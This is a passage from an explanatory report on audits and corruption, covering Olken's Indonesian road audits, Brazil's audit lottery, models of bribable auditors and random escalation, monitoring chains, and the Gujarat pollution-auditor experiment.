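The auditors examined the accounts and the building site but not who got the jobs, and the audits seem to have led officials to hire more of their relatives. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These differences are large, since only about 30% of households had such work. Officials may have been favouring their families, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Olken considers favouritism likelier, though not proven, because people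 with many social ties, whom the village could also hold to account, gained no extra jobs from the audits, and officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled work.

### Villagers as inspectors

Olken also tested a cheaper form of monitoring, by the villagers themselves. The building team had to explain its spending at three village meetings, which usually drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the local elite. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. In some villages, the researchers sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations, and a researcher read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

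| Percentage missing, without and with each measure | Main road items | Materials only | Unskilled wages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7 → 19.2 | 24.0 → 16.2 | 31.2 → 23.1 |
| Invitations | 25.2 → 23.0 | 20.9 → 22.1 | 36.9 → 18.0 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2 → 22.8 | 20.9 → 18.0 | 36.9 → 26.7 |

The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but hardly changed total losses. They roughly halved the theft of wages but had no effect on the theft of materials, and materials made up most of the cost. One explanation is that a worker who discovers that the team has billed for his unpaid labour can demand the money, whereas a thin layer of gravel harms everybody a little, so each villager can leave it to someone else to complain. Consistent with this, the invitations reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from outside the village and could not attend.

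The comment forms reduced losses only when schoolchildren took them home. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to supporters of the project.

### Brazil's public lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery, using the machinery of the national lottery. Most draws selected 60 municipalities. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent one or two weeks in each, checking how the mayor's administration had spent federal money. They looked through accounts, inspected building works and asked whether services had reached people. The agency published the reports and sent them to prosecutors, the police and the local legislature. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

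The auditors went where the draw sent them and earned no bonus for finding violations, so unlike the inspectors in Tsebelis's argument, they could not cut back when cheating became rare. But the agency had committed only to choosing fairly, not to carrying out a fixed number of audits. It held between one and seven lotteries a year, depending on the federal budget. A mayor could work out the chance of an audit in a single draw, which averaged 1.3%, but not the chance over a four-year term, which ranged from about 9% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26% in the state of Rio de Janeiro.

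### What an audit teaches

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the fact that the lottery picked some municipalities more than once. In each draw from 2006 to 2013, they compared municipalities that the agency had audited before with those facing their first audit. Because chance determined which municipalities had been audited before, any difference in what the auditors found should be an effect of the earlier audit. Previously audited municipalities had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, but mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not differ significantly.

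This result is surprising if mayors know the odds, because an audit does not raise the chance of another one, and it lowers that chance for a while, since the agency left recently audited places out of the next several lotteries. The obvious explanation is that mayors did not know the odds and learned from experience. Avis and colleagues found support for this in neighbouring municipalities. Each audit next door reduced corruption by 7.5% in those with a local AM radio station and by about 10% in those with local television. It had no detectable effect where there were no local media to report it.

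To see how much a mayor might learn from a single audit, suppose that the mayor gives an initial estimate of the risk the same weight as 20 terms of experience, as Avis and colleagues assume in their model. An estimate of 15% is then equivalent to having seen 3 audits in 20 terms. It rises to 4/21, or 19%, after a term with an audit and falls to 3/21, or 14%, after a term without one, a difference of about 5 percentage points. In the model's simulations, a 10-point rise in the audit probability reduces corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, so 5 points would account for a good part of the 8% difference. The simulated effects, however, depend on the assumed weight of 20.

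Mayors may equally have learned that being audited has worse consequences than they had thought. Avis and colleagues also fitted a model based on this explanation, but they could not distinguish between the two explanations with their data. In the notation of the truck example, an audit may raise a mayor's estimate of y, d or F, and an increase in any of these estimates has the same effect on the decision to steal.

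### What an announcement does

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) isolated the effect of expecting an audit. In May 2009 the CGU drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual audit risk to 25%, while the risk in the rest of Brazil stayed at about 5%. The study compared the 30 warned municipalities that the CGU audited in 2010 with 90 others from the ordinary lottery.

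The warning greatly reduced corruption in *procurement*, the buying of goods and services. Auditors found evidence of corruption in about 32% of purchases in the ordinary municipalities, and the rate was about 15 percentage points lower in the warned ones. Nearly all of the reduction was in purchases where officials could restrict who could bid. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and did not change significantly.

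The share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement also fell, by about 10 percentage points from 18%. This result is less reliable because the auditors rarely recorded how much money a violation involved. Zamboni and Litschig counted the whole sum under inspection whenever the auditors found corruption, and the difference is not statistically significant if they don't. The result for the number of purchases does not have this problem, but the study covered so few municipalities that the true effect could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percentage points.

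The same warning had no measurable effect on health care. In the ordinary municipalities, about half of households said that community health workers visited less than the required once a month, and 63% said that the health post was often closed when it should have been open. Households gave much the same answers where the mayor had received a letter. The warning also didn't affect a cash benefit for poor families, but there was little cheating to prevent. Only about 14% of the families received an amount that did not match their income.

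### What the responses imply about penalties

A violation is worthwhile if ydF is less than g. Both experiments changed only y, the chance of an audit, so officials' responses give a rough idea of dF, the loss they expect from an audit.

If an Indonesian official steals when the audit risk is 4% but not when an audit is certain, the gain from theft, g, is more than 0.04 × dF but less than dF, the loss the official expects if audited. So dF is between 1 and 25 times g. An official who steals even when an audit is certain must expect to lose less than the theft brings in. The same reasoning applies to a Brazilian official whose audit risk rises from 5% to 25%.

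| | Audit risk | Response | dF where cheating stopped | dF where cheating continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village roads, Indonesia | 4% → 100% | Fell by about 30% | 1 to 25 times g | Less than g |
| Procurement, Brazil | 5% → 25% | Fell by about half | 4 to 20 times g | Less than 4 times g |
| Absence of health staff, Brazil | 5% → 25% | No measurable change | – | Less than 4 times g |

These ranges assume that officials believed the announced risk and cared only about the average result. If the Indonesian villagers thought the agency had a 50% chance of not coming, the limit in the last column of the first row would be twice g. Even so, audits in Indonesia were already as frequent as they could be, so it seems that only better evidence or heavier penalties could have saved most of the money that disappeared.

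Auditors of the Indonesian road projects found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but the problems were usually procedural. Half of the villages had not kept the expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for inviting tenders, and 17% lacked receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone stole them. Olken judged that few cases, if any, contained enough evidence to prosecute. Village heads therefore had more to fear from voters than from judges. Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

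Corrupt auditors do not seem to be the main explanation for the mild reports, although they could also have produced them. Olken's engineers filled in the same checklist as the auditors without seeing the auditors' answers. The two sets of scores agreed to some extent, and villages where the auditors found better administration had less money missing. This comparison was an informal version of the back-checks that researchers later tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

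Zamboni and Litschig explain the contrast within Brazil along similar lines. Procurement officials must document every step of a purchase, so an audit can produce evidence for a court, and the penalties include up to six years in prison. A health worker who stays at home can dispute a patient's complaint and at worst loses the job, so d and F in the truck example's notation are both low. Neighbours and local staff can see how many children a family on the cash benefit has and roughly how well off it is, so cheating can be detected without an audit, as it can with Danish wages.

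### Weak courts and frightened mayors

Avis and colleagues found that an earlier audit in Brazil raised the chance of legal action, meaning a police crackdown on corruption or the conviction of a mayor, by 0.5 percentage points a year, a relative increase of about 20%. The increase was concentrated in municipalities with their own court district. They attribute 72% of the audits' effect on corruption to the fear of such non-electoral penalties and most of the rest to the fear of losing votes. This split depends heavily on their model, but it is consistent with their finding that second-term mayors, who could not run again, responded about as much as first-term mayors.

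The 20% increase in the risk of legal action is small in absolute terms. According to the model, a mayor of average corruption has about a 10% chance of facing legal action per term without an audit and a 12% chance with one. If this difference of about 2.1 percentage points were all a corrupt official had to fear from an audit, raising the audit risk to 25% would deter a theft only if the official expected the loss from legal action to be nearly 200 times the gain from the theft (0.25 × 0.021 × 190 ≈ 1).

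A prison sentence might be that bad compared with a small bribe. But it seems more likely that officials overestimated the chance of punishment or also feared other consequences, such as a scandal on local radio or the loss of federal funds. If they overestimated the chance, part of the deterrent effect could wear off as they learned how seldom an audit leads to a conviction.

### Displacement and fading

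An official who expects an audit can steal less, or can steal in ways the auditor won't notice. In Brazil the measure of corruption came from the auditors themselves, so better concealment would have looked like greater honesty. The Indonesian evidence is stronger on this point because engineers measured the roads instead of relying on the accounts. They found that the prices in the accounts were accurate and all the missing money was in the quantities, which shows that the villagers thought overstating quantities was the safest way to steal. The price of gravel is easy to look up, but checking how much of it is in a road requires digging.

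Both Brazilian teams looked for signs of concealment. Zamboni and Litschig found a similar improvement when they counted only violations that are hard to hide, such as using a restricted form of bidding for a purchase too large to qualify. Avis and colleagues found that officials in previously audited places had neither changed their methods of corruption nor moved spending to sectors where corruption was less common. Mayors would have struggled to predict which sectors the auditors would examine next, which may have discouraged them from trying.

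A bigger gap in the evidence concerns money that the CGU had no power to audit, including funds from state governments and shared tax revenue. Officials may have stolen more of that money instead, or delayed theft until the year of high risk was over. Zamboni and Litschig found no change in the level or make-up of municipal spending from 2009 to 2011, which makes large shifts less likely but does not rule them out. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, found that mayors who faced a higher audit risk asked for less money for infrastructure projects. If some of those projects would have been useful, the audit risk that reduced corruption also left towns without roads or drains they could have used.

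The evidence on whether the effect of audits fades is mixed. Avis and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how many years had passed since the audit. Zamboni and Litschig could not tell whether the effect would last, because the increase in audit risk they studied lasted only a year, but they describe several cases elsewhere in which monitoring became less effective. In Puerto Rico, audits shortly before an election reduced corruption by about 67%, but the next round of audits found no difference. When the city of Buenos Aires began to monitor what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by 15% at first but were only 10% lower nine months later. In India, checks on nurses' attendance worked for a while but had no effect after a year and a half, because the officials running the scheme had undermined it.

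Even a temporary effect may be worth the cost. An audit in Indonesia cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for much less money. This is plausible because Brazilian procurement officials responded to a 25% chance. The extra audits in Brazil cost about $1.2 million, and Zamboni and Litschig estimate that they saved about $6 million, even if officials had stolen or wasted only a tenth of the money involved in corrupt purchases.

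### What became of the lottery

In August 2015, the CGU changed how it selects municipalities. An ordinance (CGU, 2015) lets it use either a public lottery or a *vulnerability matrix*, a score that combines several indicators. A local news report, *Ribeirão das Neves entra em programa de fiscalização de repasses de recursos*, describes 12 indicators, which cover economic and social development, the size of federal transfers, transparency, and the agency's own earlier records. The head of the agency, Valdir Simão, said the matrix would make the choice of targets more intelligent. The CGU did not drop the lottery at once, and announced another draw in *Portaria nº 940, de 25 de maio de 2016* (2016).

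Like computer screening of tax returns, the matrix sends auditors where they are more likely to find something, but it also lets the mayor of a prosperous town with small transfers infer that an audit is unlikely. CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* records audits in 374 municipalities in 2025, about 7% of the country's total. Every mayor would have faced roughly that risk under a pure lottery, whereas under a matrix the risk can be several times higher for some mayors and close to zero for others. Researchers also lose the random comparison they used to measure the effect of the audits, because places with high scores would differ from the rest even without audits.

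## Bribable auditors: what random escalation adds to the cost of corruption

Auditors in Brazil and Indonesia seem to have reported more or less what they found, and inspectors in the models so far do the same. But a bribed inspector carries out the audit, sees the violation, and sells the violator a clean report. Adding more audits of the same kind may then achieve little, because the violator can bribe the inspector each time. The inspector's employer can instead use *random escalation*, which means randomly picking some of the cases that passed the first check and sending them to a second, more expensive one.

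### A free auditor who colludes and an honest one who costs money

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies a firm whose manager knows how productive it can be, while the shareholders do not. A manager who could produce a lot can pretend otherwise, deliver less and keep the difference. The shareholders can send an auditor to check, but even an honest auditor sometimes finds nothing when the manager is lying. A clean report therefore does not prove that the manager bribed the auditor.

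In Kofman and Lawarree's model, shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs them nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who costs money but never colludes. They show that the best contract may rely on the internal auditor and add external audits at random.

Heavier punishment is a poor substitute for the external auditor because it increases the bribe a manager will pay for the internal auditor's silence. If a bad report costs the manager 500, the manager will pay up to 500 to avoid it, and shareholders must offer the auditor about as much to tell the truth. Doubling the punishment doubles both amounts. Kofman and Lawarree therefore find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments can be unlimited and audits are free, and that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

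The article assumes that the external auditor is honest. The working paper behind it, *Collusion in hierarchical agency*, also considers a self-interested external auditor and finds that the best contract stays the same. In another of its models, the shareholders do best to let the collusion happen.

### The price of silence

The simple model below is this report's own. It keeps the two kinds of auditor but leaves out the manager's contract. A food importer can make an extra g = 100 by passing off a spoiled consignment as sound. A port officer inspects every consignment and always recognises a spoiled one, but will sell a clean report. If nobody checked the officer's work, the officer would charge b0 = 10, enough to compensate for the trouble and guilt.

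A consignment that the officer has passed goes, with probability q, to a second inspector, who is honest and detects a spoiled consignment with probability d = 0.8. If the second inspector detects one, the importer loses F = 500, which includes the extra 100, and the officer loses W = 200 in wages and pension.

The officer now risks losing W with probability qd, and will not accept less than b0 + qdW. The importer has to pay that bribe and also expects to lose qdF in penalties. The sum of the two is the *corruption cost*, the least that the importer must expect to pay to get a spoiled consignment past both checks:

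**corruption cost = b0 + qd(F + W)**

With these numbers it is 10 + 560q, which equals the importer's gain of 100 when q = 90/560, or about 16%. Any higher q makes the violation unprofitable.

| Escalation rate q | Lowest bribe the officer accepts | Importer's expected penalty | Corruption cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 10% | 26 | 40 | 66 |
| 16% | 36 | 64 | 100 |
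| 25% | 50 | 100 | 150 |

If a second inspection costs 40, escalating 16% of consignments costs about 6.4 per consignment, while inspecting all of them twice would cost 40.

Random escalation deters both the importer and the officer. If the officer had nothing to lose (W = 0), the port would have to escalate 22.5% of consignments. If there were no port officer at all, the importer would also save the bribe, and the honest inspector would have to open 25% of consignments, at a cost of 10 each on average. So even an officer who always takes bribes saves the port about 3.6 per consignment, because the importer has to pay the bribe. An officer who costs more than that is worth employing only if the first check has another benefit, such as catching honest mistakes.

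Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, price a bribe the same way. Their monitor loses a wage if the employer discovers a false report, so the lowest bribe the monitor will accept is the wage times the probability of discovery, plus enough to overcome any scruples. They then vary the wage in secret, so the violator does not know how much to offer.

### When the two sides agree on the bribe

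An officer could ask for more than the minimum bribe. Suppose there is no escalation, and the importer ships the spoiled food first and bargains afterwards. The officer's silence would then save the importer the penalty of 500, and the officer would accept 10. If they agree on the midpoint, the bribe is 255, and an importer who foresaw this would not have shipped the food.

An importer who agrees on the bribe in advance avoids that problem. The importer and the auditor can make a deal whenever the gain of 100 exceeds their joint cost, and bargaining only determines how they split the surplus. The corruption cost is therefore the safe figure to plan with, since it assumes that the violator has arranged the bribe beforehand.

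Economists usually model bribes paid after a supervisor has found something, in exchange for misreporting it. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) also model bribes paid earlier, in exchange for not looking. They show that an employer can ignore these earlier bribes if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

A violator might also save money by paying only when caught. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) models a tax-funded body that judges people's reputations, and distinguishes tax cheats who bribe the body in every round from those who pay only after it catches them. Suppose the port officer overlooks half of all spoiled consignments, and the importer pays the same price as before but only if the officer notices. The corruption cost falls to 5 + 480q, and the port has to escalate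 about 20% instead of 16%.

### A second inspector who also has a price

Now suppose the second inspector is corruptible too, and will skip the inspection for a bribe of b2 = 50. An honest second inspection would cost the importer and the officer a combined 0.8 × 700 = 560 on average, so they would pay 50 to prevent it.

How much escalation still adds depends on when the importer can bribe the inspector. If the importer can wait to see whether the port picks the consignment, it pays only when the port does. Escalation then adds q times the smaller of b2 and d(F + W), which is 50q. If the importer has to pay before the draw, it loses the bribe even when the port doesn't pick the consignment. Escalation then adds the smaller of b2 and qd(F + W).

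| Second inspector | What escalation adds | At q = 16% | At q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 560q | 90 | 560 |
| Bribed after the draw | 50q | 8 | 50 |
| Bribed before the draw | smaller of 50 and 560q | 50 | 50 |
| One of four, drawn late and in secret | smaller of 200 and 560q | 90 | 200 |

Escalation has to add 90 to the importer's expected cost to deter him, and one corruptible inspector cannot add that much at any escalation rate, whether the importer pays the bribe before or after the draw. To restore deterrence at q = 16%, the inspector's price would have to rise to 90 if the importer pays before the draw, but to 560 if he pays afterwards. A port loses most of the value of the second check if it tells importers in advance which consignments it will reopen.

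A pool of inspectors helps because the importer cannot tell whom to pay. Suppose the port has four, each of whom would take a bribe of 50, and picks one at the last moment without telling the importer. Bribing one costs 50 but removes only a quarter of a risk worth 90, or 22.5. Bribing all four removes the whole risk but costs 200. The importer does best to bribe no one, so escalation adds the full 90 again. Two inspectors would just be enough with these numbers, but four leave a margin in case the inspectors would accept less.

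The importer's identity also has to be kept secret from the inspectors. Otherwise, the inspector who receives the file can phone the importer and offer to lose it for 50, however large the pool is. The port could hide the importer's identity by giving inspectors coded samples. But if the four inspectors have a boss who can sell all of their reports together, the importer needs to bribe only the boss.

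### Two corruptible inspectors who watch each other

Sometimes neither an honest outsider nor secrecy is available. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, mention the US tax authority, which may not show tax returns to anyone outside the Treasury Department. They ask what an employer can do when every supervisor will take a bribe and the violator can offer one to each of them.

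Suppose the violator's secret is worth 100 and the employer sends two supervisors at once. If their reports differ, the truthful supervisor, who has proof, gets a reward of 60, and the liar pays a penalty of 60. The violator can afford to bribe each supervisor with at most 50. If the other supervisor lies, a supervisor gets 60 for telling the truth and 50 for lying. If the other tells the truth, a supervisor gets nothing for telling the truth and loses 10 by lying (the 50 bribe minus the 60 penalty). Telling the truth is better either way, although both would be richer if both lied. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two people each do what is individually best and both end up worse off.

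Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so the employer might send the second only 20% of the time and raise the penalty to compensate. But if the supervisors do not know whether they are first or second, collusion remains a possible equilibrium however large the penalty, because supervisors who expect each other to take the bribe also expect that nobody will expose them. Even with a reward of 95, a supervisor who does not know the order would accept a bribe of about 16, well below the 83 the violator could afford, because there is only a one-in-six chance of being second and having a colleague to expose.

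It also fails if the second supervisor always knows. That supervisor demands 95 to stay silent, and the violator pays because the secret is worth 100 to him. The first supervisor foresees this and will lie for a very small bribe. A reward above 100 would prevent this, but Kofman and Lawarree rule it out because the violator and a supervisor could then profit by staging an exposure and sharing the reward.

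Kofman and Lawarree's solution is to tell the second supervisor only some of the time. If the chance of being told is 50%, the first supervisor runs a 10% risk of meeting a colleague who knows there is a bribe to expose and demands at least 95 to stay silent. The violator cannot tell whether a colleague has been told, and offering 95 to everyone would cost 114 on average. Their formulas imply that a penalty of just over 805 then raises the lowest acceptable bribe above what the violator can afford.

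That is a heavy penalty for a secret worth 100. The scheme also requires that the two supervisors cannot talk to each other, so it would be hard to use in a small port where the two inspectors have lunch together. Kofman and Lawarree note that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated.

### The cheapest path sets the security of the whole

A violator can usually get past a system of checks in several ways. *Attack Trees*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, diagrams such alternatives with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it on branches below. The costs of steps that must all be completed are added together, and when the attacker can choose between options, only the cheapest counts. If a safe contains $100,000, its owner can ignore any attack that would cost more.

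Each complete route through the tree is an *attack path*. The table lists five attack paths for the importer, assuming an escalation rate of 16% and four second inspectors. It also includes a lottery official who will keep a consignment out of the draw for a bribe of 30, and a forger who charges 70 for papers that both inspectors will mistake for genuine.

| Attack path | Cost to the importer |
|---|---|
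| Bribe the officer and risk a second inspection | 100 |
| Bribe the officer and all four second inspectors | 210 |
| Bribe the officer and the lottery official | 40 |
| Bribe the officer, find out about the draw, then bribe the chosen inspector | 18 |
| Buy forged papers | 70 |

The corruption cost of the whole system is 18. Doubling the escalation rate would raise the cost of the first path to 190 and the port's spending to about 13 per consignment, but the importer would take the fourth path and pay 26. Keeping the draw secret closes that path and raises the corruption cost to 40. An honest lottery raises it to 70, but the 16% rate doesn't deter anyone until the port has also dealt with the forger. Making the second path more expensive wouldn't help, because it already costs more than the importer can gain.

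*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) puts the defender's costs in the same diagram as the attacker's. The attacker looks for the cheapest path, and the defender looks for the cheapest way to make that path expensive. At the port, a sealed envelope may well add more to the cost of corruption than another inspector would.

Designers of blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement, make the same comparison. *Mitigating Challenges in Ethereum's Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2024) defines the cost of corruption as what an adversary must bear to break a security property, and calls a system robust when that cost is much greater than any possible profit. The people who run these computers put down deposits, which the system can destroy if they cheat. These deposits correspond to W in the port example, and *STAKESURE* (2024)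 calculates how much they raise the cost of corruption.

The words "much greater" matter because, at a corruption cost of 100, the port deters an importer who gains 100 but not one who gains 150. The second importer would lose 50 more if caught, so F is 550, and deterring them takes an escalation rate of just over 23%, which costs about 9.3 per consignment.

### Where random escalation fails

In the port example, most of the deterrence comes from a penalty five times the size of the gain. If the law only took back the importer's 100 and did nothing to the officer, the corruption cost would be 10 + 80q. Even if the port inspected everything twice, that would be 90, less than the importer's gain. If the officer still stood to lose 200, an escalation rate of 37.5% would be enough. A regulator that cannot fine companies may therefore still deter them by penalizing the people who certify their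 work.

Ortner and Chassang assume that once the monitor has filed a false report, the employer can punish the monitor but no longer has the evidence to convict the violator. At the port, this would happen if the shops had already sold the food but the officer's records showed that something was wrong. Only the officer could then be punished, so the corruption cost would be 10 + 160q and the port would have to escalate 56% of consignments.

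**Irreversible harm.** Deterrence is not enough if some violators cannot be deterred and the damage is permanent. Suppose that one consignment in 1,000 brings its importer a gain of 10,000 if it gets through. If caught, the importer loses that gain and another 400, so F is 10,400. Even if every consignment had a second inspection, the corruption cost would be only 8,490, so this importer will always try. If such a consignment does 100,000 of harm, the average harm is 100 per consignment. A second inspection before release would stop 13% of these consignments at an escalation rate of 16%, and 80% at a rate of 100%. Raising the rate from 16% to 100% would cost about 34 per consignment and prevent about 67 of harm, so the port should inspect everything twice instead of choosing at random. A second inspection after the food has gone on sale would be too late to prevent any of the harm, even if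 it always found the culprit.

**Repeated attempts.** An importer who sends ten spoiled consignments through the same officer pays a smaller bribe per consignment, because the officer can lose the job only once. At an escalation rate of 16%, the officer has a 75% chance of exposure and wants about 160 for the whole batch, instead of 36 for each consignment. The importer also expects to pay 643 in penalties, for a total of about 800. The scheme gains 1,000, so the port would have to escalate about 21% of consignments to deter it. The port could instead rotate its officers so that no importer deals with the same one twice, or reopen every case that an exposed officer had handled. Reopening cases would make large schemes very risky, but the port would still need a rate of at least 16% to deter an importer who cheats only once.

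Repeated attempts are a bigger problem when the violator needs only one success and can start again after a failure, for instance under a new company name. If every consignment has a second inspection that misses 20% of violations, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. The penalty therefore has to apply to the person behind the company.

Brazil held its audit lottery in public, which made it difficult to rig, but most organisations choose cases in private. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that outsiders can hardly verify whether anyone has followed a random policy, because almost any selection of cases could have come up by chance.

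However, randomness makes it hard for an importer who bribes a lottery official to tell whether the official rigged the draw. At a rate of 16%, a consignment has an 84% chance of escaping the draw anyway, so the official could take the importer's 30 and do nothing. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) finds a similar problem among scientists who secretly agree to request each other's papers for review. If the organisers assign reviewers partly at random, a partner who has stopped making requests looks the same as an unlucky one. The conspirators can end the arrangement after several misses in a row, but if a loyal partner gets the paper only half of the time, there is a 12.5% chance that they will miss three in a row. Waiting longer would spare more loyal partners, but it would also give disloyal ones more rounds of help that they don't return. This uncertainty protects the port less against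 old friends than against strangers, because old friends may trust each other without proof.

**Discretion.** If the port officer decides which consignments are checked again, an officer who has sold a clean report will not choose the consignment it covers. The importer then faces no risk, whatever share of consignments the port officially escalates, and the corruption cost returns to 10.

A manager who decides whether to order a second inspection is another person to bribe, and also has a budget. Suppose the manager pays for a second inspection only when it should recover its cost, and detecting a violation is worth 200. By the formula x = k/(dr), the manager will act only if at least a quarter of the consignments that the officer passes are spoiled. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) find that if an employer cannot commit to audits and the auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, the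 auditor can be completely useless, and even very stiff sanctions on fraud do not make auditing worthwhile.

Paying the manager for each violation found would create a different problem. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) analyses it for an inspector whose superiors see only the number of detections. In its example, 80% of people offend when the chance of detection is 20%, and 20% offend when it is 80%, so the inspector catches 16% of the population either way. The superiors cannot tell these cases apart, so the inspector chooses the one that takes less work. No reward based on detections can push the chance of detection above 50%, because the number of catches peaks there, with half of the population still offending. Doubling the fine halves that limit and leaves just as many people offending. If the gains from offending are distributed differently, a higher fine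 can even increase offending.

In this model, inspectors who strongly want to prevent offences already check a great deal without a bounty. A bounty makes them check less, because more offences mean more detections.

Felli and Hortala-Vallve offer a counterexample from large organisations in *Preventing Collusion through Discretion*. They find that giving middle managers more power can prevent them from colluding with the workers below them, provided the two sides do not know everything about each other. An importer and an officer who have done business for years may know each other too well for this to help. It seems safer to let officials add cases to the random draw but never remove any.

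### Who checks the last checker?

The port's inspectors would be harder to bribe if they had more to lose. For this reason, Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) proposed paying enforcers well. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* sets out the calculation. An enforcer caught taking a bribe loses the job and earns only the wage from the next best one. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, nine bribes succeed for every one that fails, so the enforcer's wage must exceed the alternative wage by at least nine times the bribe.

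Such wages are expensive, but *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a summary, explains that the government can recover the cost by charging enforcers an entrance fee. If the port officer had 400 to lose instead of 200, the escalation rate would fall from 16% to 12.5%. That would save about 1.4 per consignment, or 1,400 a year for an officer who handles 1,000 consignments.

Becker and Stigler preferred a second proposal. In a passage quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), they contrast penalising signs of weak enforcement with an approach that "rewards success". They also wanted private firms to take over much of law enforcement. Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed.

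High wages deter an enforcer from taking bribes only if somebody exposes those who do, and that person may take bribes too. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra point out in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* that an auditor who takes a bribe may later have to pay one to a superior. This weakens the first penalty and every penalty after it. If the importer and the officer could each bribe the second inspector with half of what they would otherwise lose, the port would have to escalate 32% of consignments instead of 16%.

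The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested turning the chain of monitors into a circle, in which B monitors A, C checks B's monitoring, and A checks C's. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that such a circle seems vulnerable to collusion, because the monitors indirectly control their own monitors.

Strulovici then examines an endless chain of monitors. The first investigates a possible crime and either accuses the suspect or closes the case. A second investigates whether the accusation was honest, a third investigates the second, and so on. Investigations cost money and sometimes fail to find the truth. A monitor who discovers a false accusation can report it for a reward or take a bribe from the accuser to stay silent.

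Rewards must rise from one monitor to the next for two reasons. The reward for exposing a liar must be at least as large as the liar's penalty, because the liar would pay up to that amount for silence. The penalty for a false accusation must in turn be larger than the reward for making one, because some false accusations go undetected. Suppose the first monitor earns 500 for an accusation and the second would expose a false one 80% of the time. The penalty must then be at least 500/0.8 = 625, and so must the second monitor's reward. At the same detection rate, the tenth monitor's reward must be above 3,700. Rewards grow more slowly if some monitors accuse without investigating, but Strulovici proves that they must eventually exceed any fixed budget. If rewards are capped, none of the monitors investigates truthfully, including the first.

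The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours in the chain can always make a deal. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically, and suggests that several monitors at each level might make collusion harder. Kofman and Lawarree's model, which has two supervisors, avoids this problem partly because it does not allow false accusations. In their model, a truthful supervisor has proof that the employer can check without hiring a third supervisor.

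The port also avoids it, because its second inspector is assumed to be honest. This is a strong assumption about that inspector, but it requires much less of the profession as a whole. With 1,000 consignments a year, the port needs an honest inspector for about 160 of them and can leave the rest to officers who would all take a bribe. Random escalation therefore lets the port manage with few honest people, provided that it can identify them.

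Another way to end the chain is to test the checker with cases whose answer the employer already knows. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) gives the example of a restaurant owner who sometimes secretly takes money from the till. The employee who counts the till gets paid only if the report is right, so the employee has to count the money, and no third person has to check the count. Rahman applies the same idea to a worker and a monitor, where the owner secretly tells the worker to slack off now and then to see whether the monitor notices. The worker then knows the answer too and can sell it to the monitor, which Rahman acknowledges the contract does not prevent. The restaurant owner avoids this problem by taking the money herself. A large port would have to employ someone to prepare its test consignments, and an officer could bribe that person to identify them.

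## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: random back-checks in a field experiment

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, which made it easier for them to get a clean report than for the importer in the port example, who had to offer the officer a bribe. In 2009, four economists and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, began a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of the participating plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the auditors and the plants responded.

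### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit scheme in 1996 because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. A team of auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney emissions, and sent its report to the plant and the board.

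The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board disqualify auditors who filed false reports. In practice, the board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board never followed them up, but lost the case.

Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

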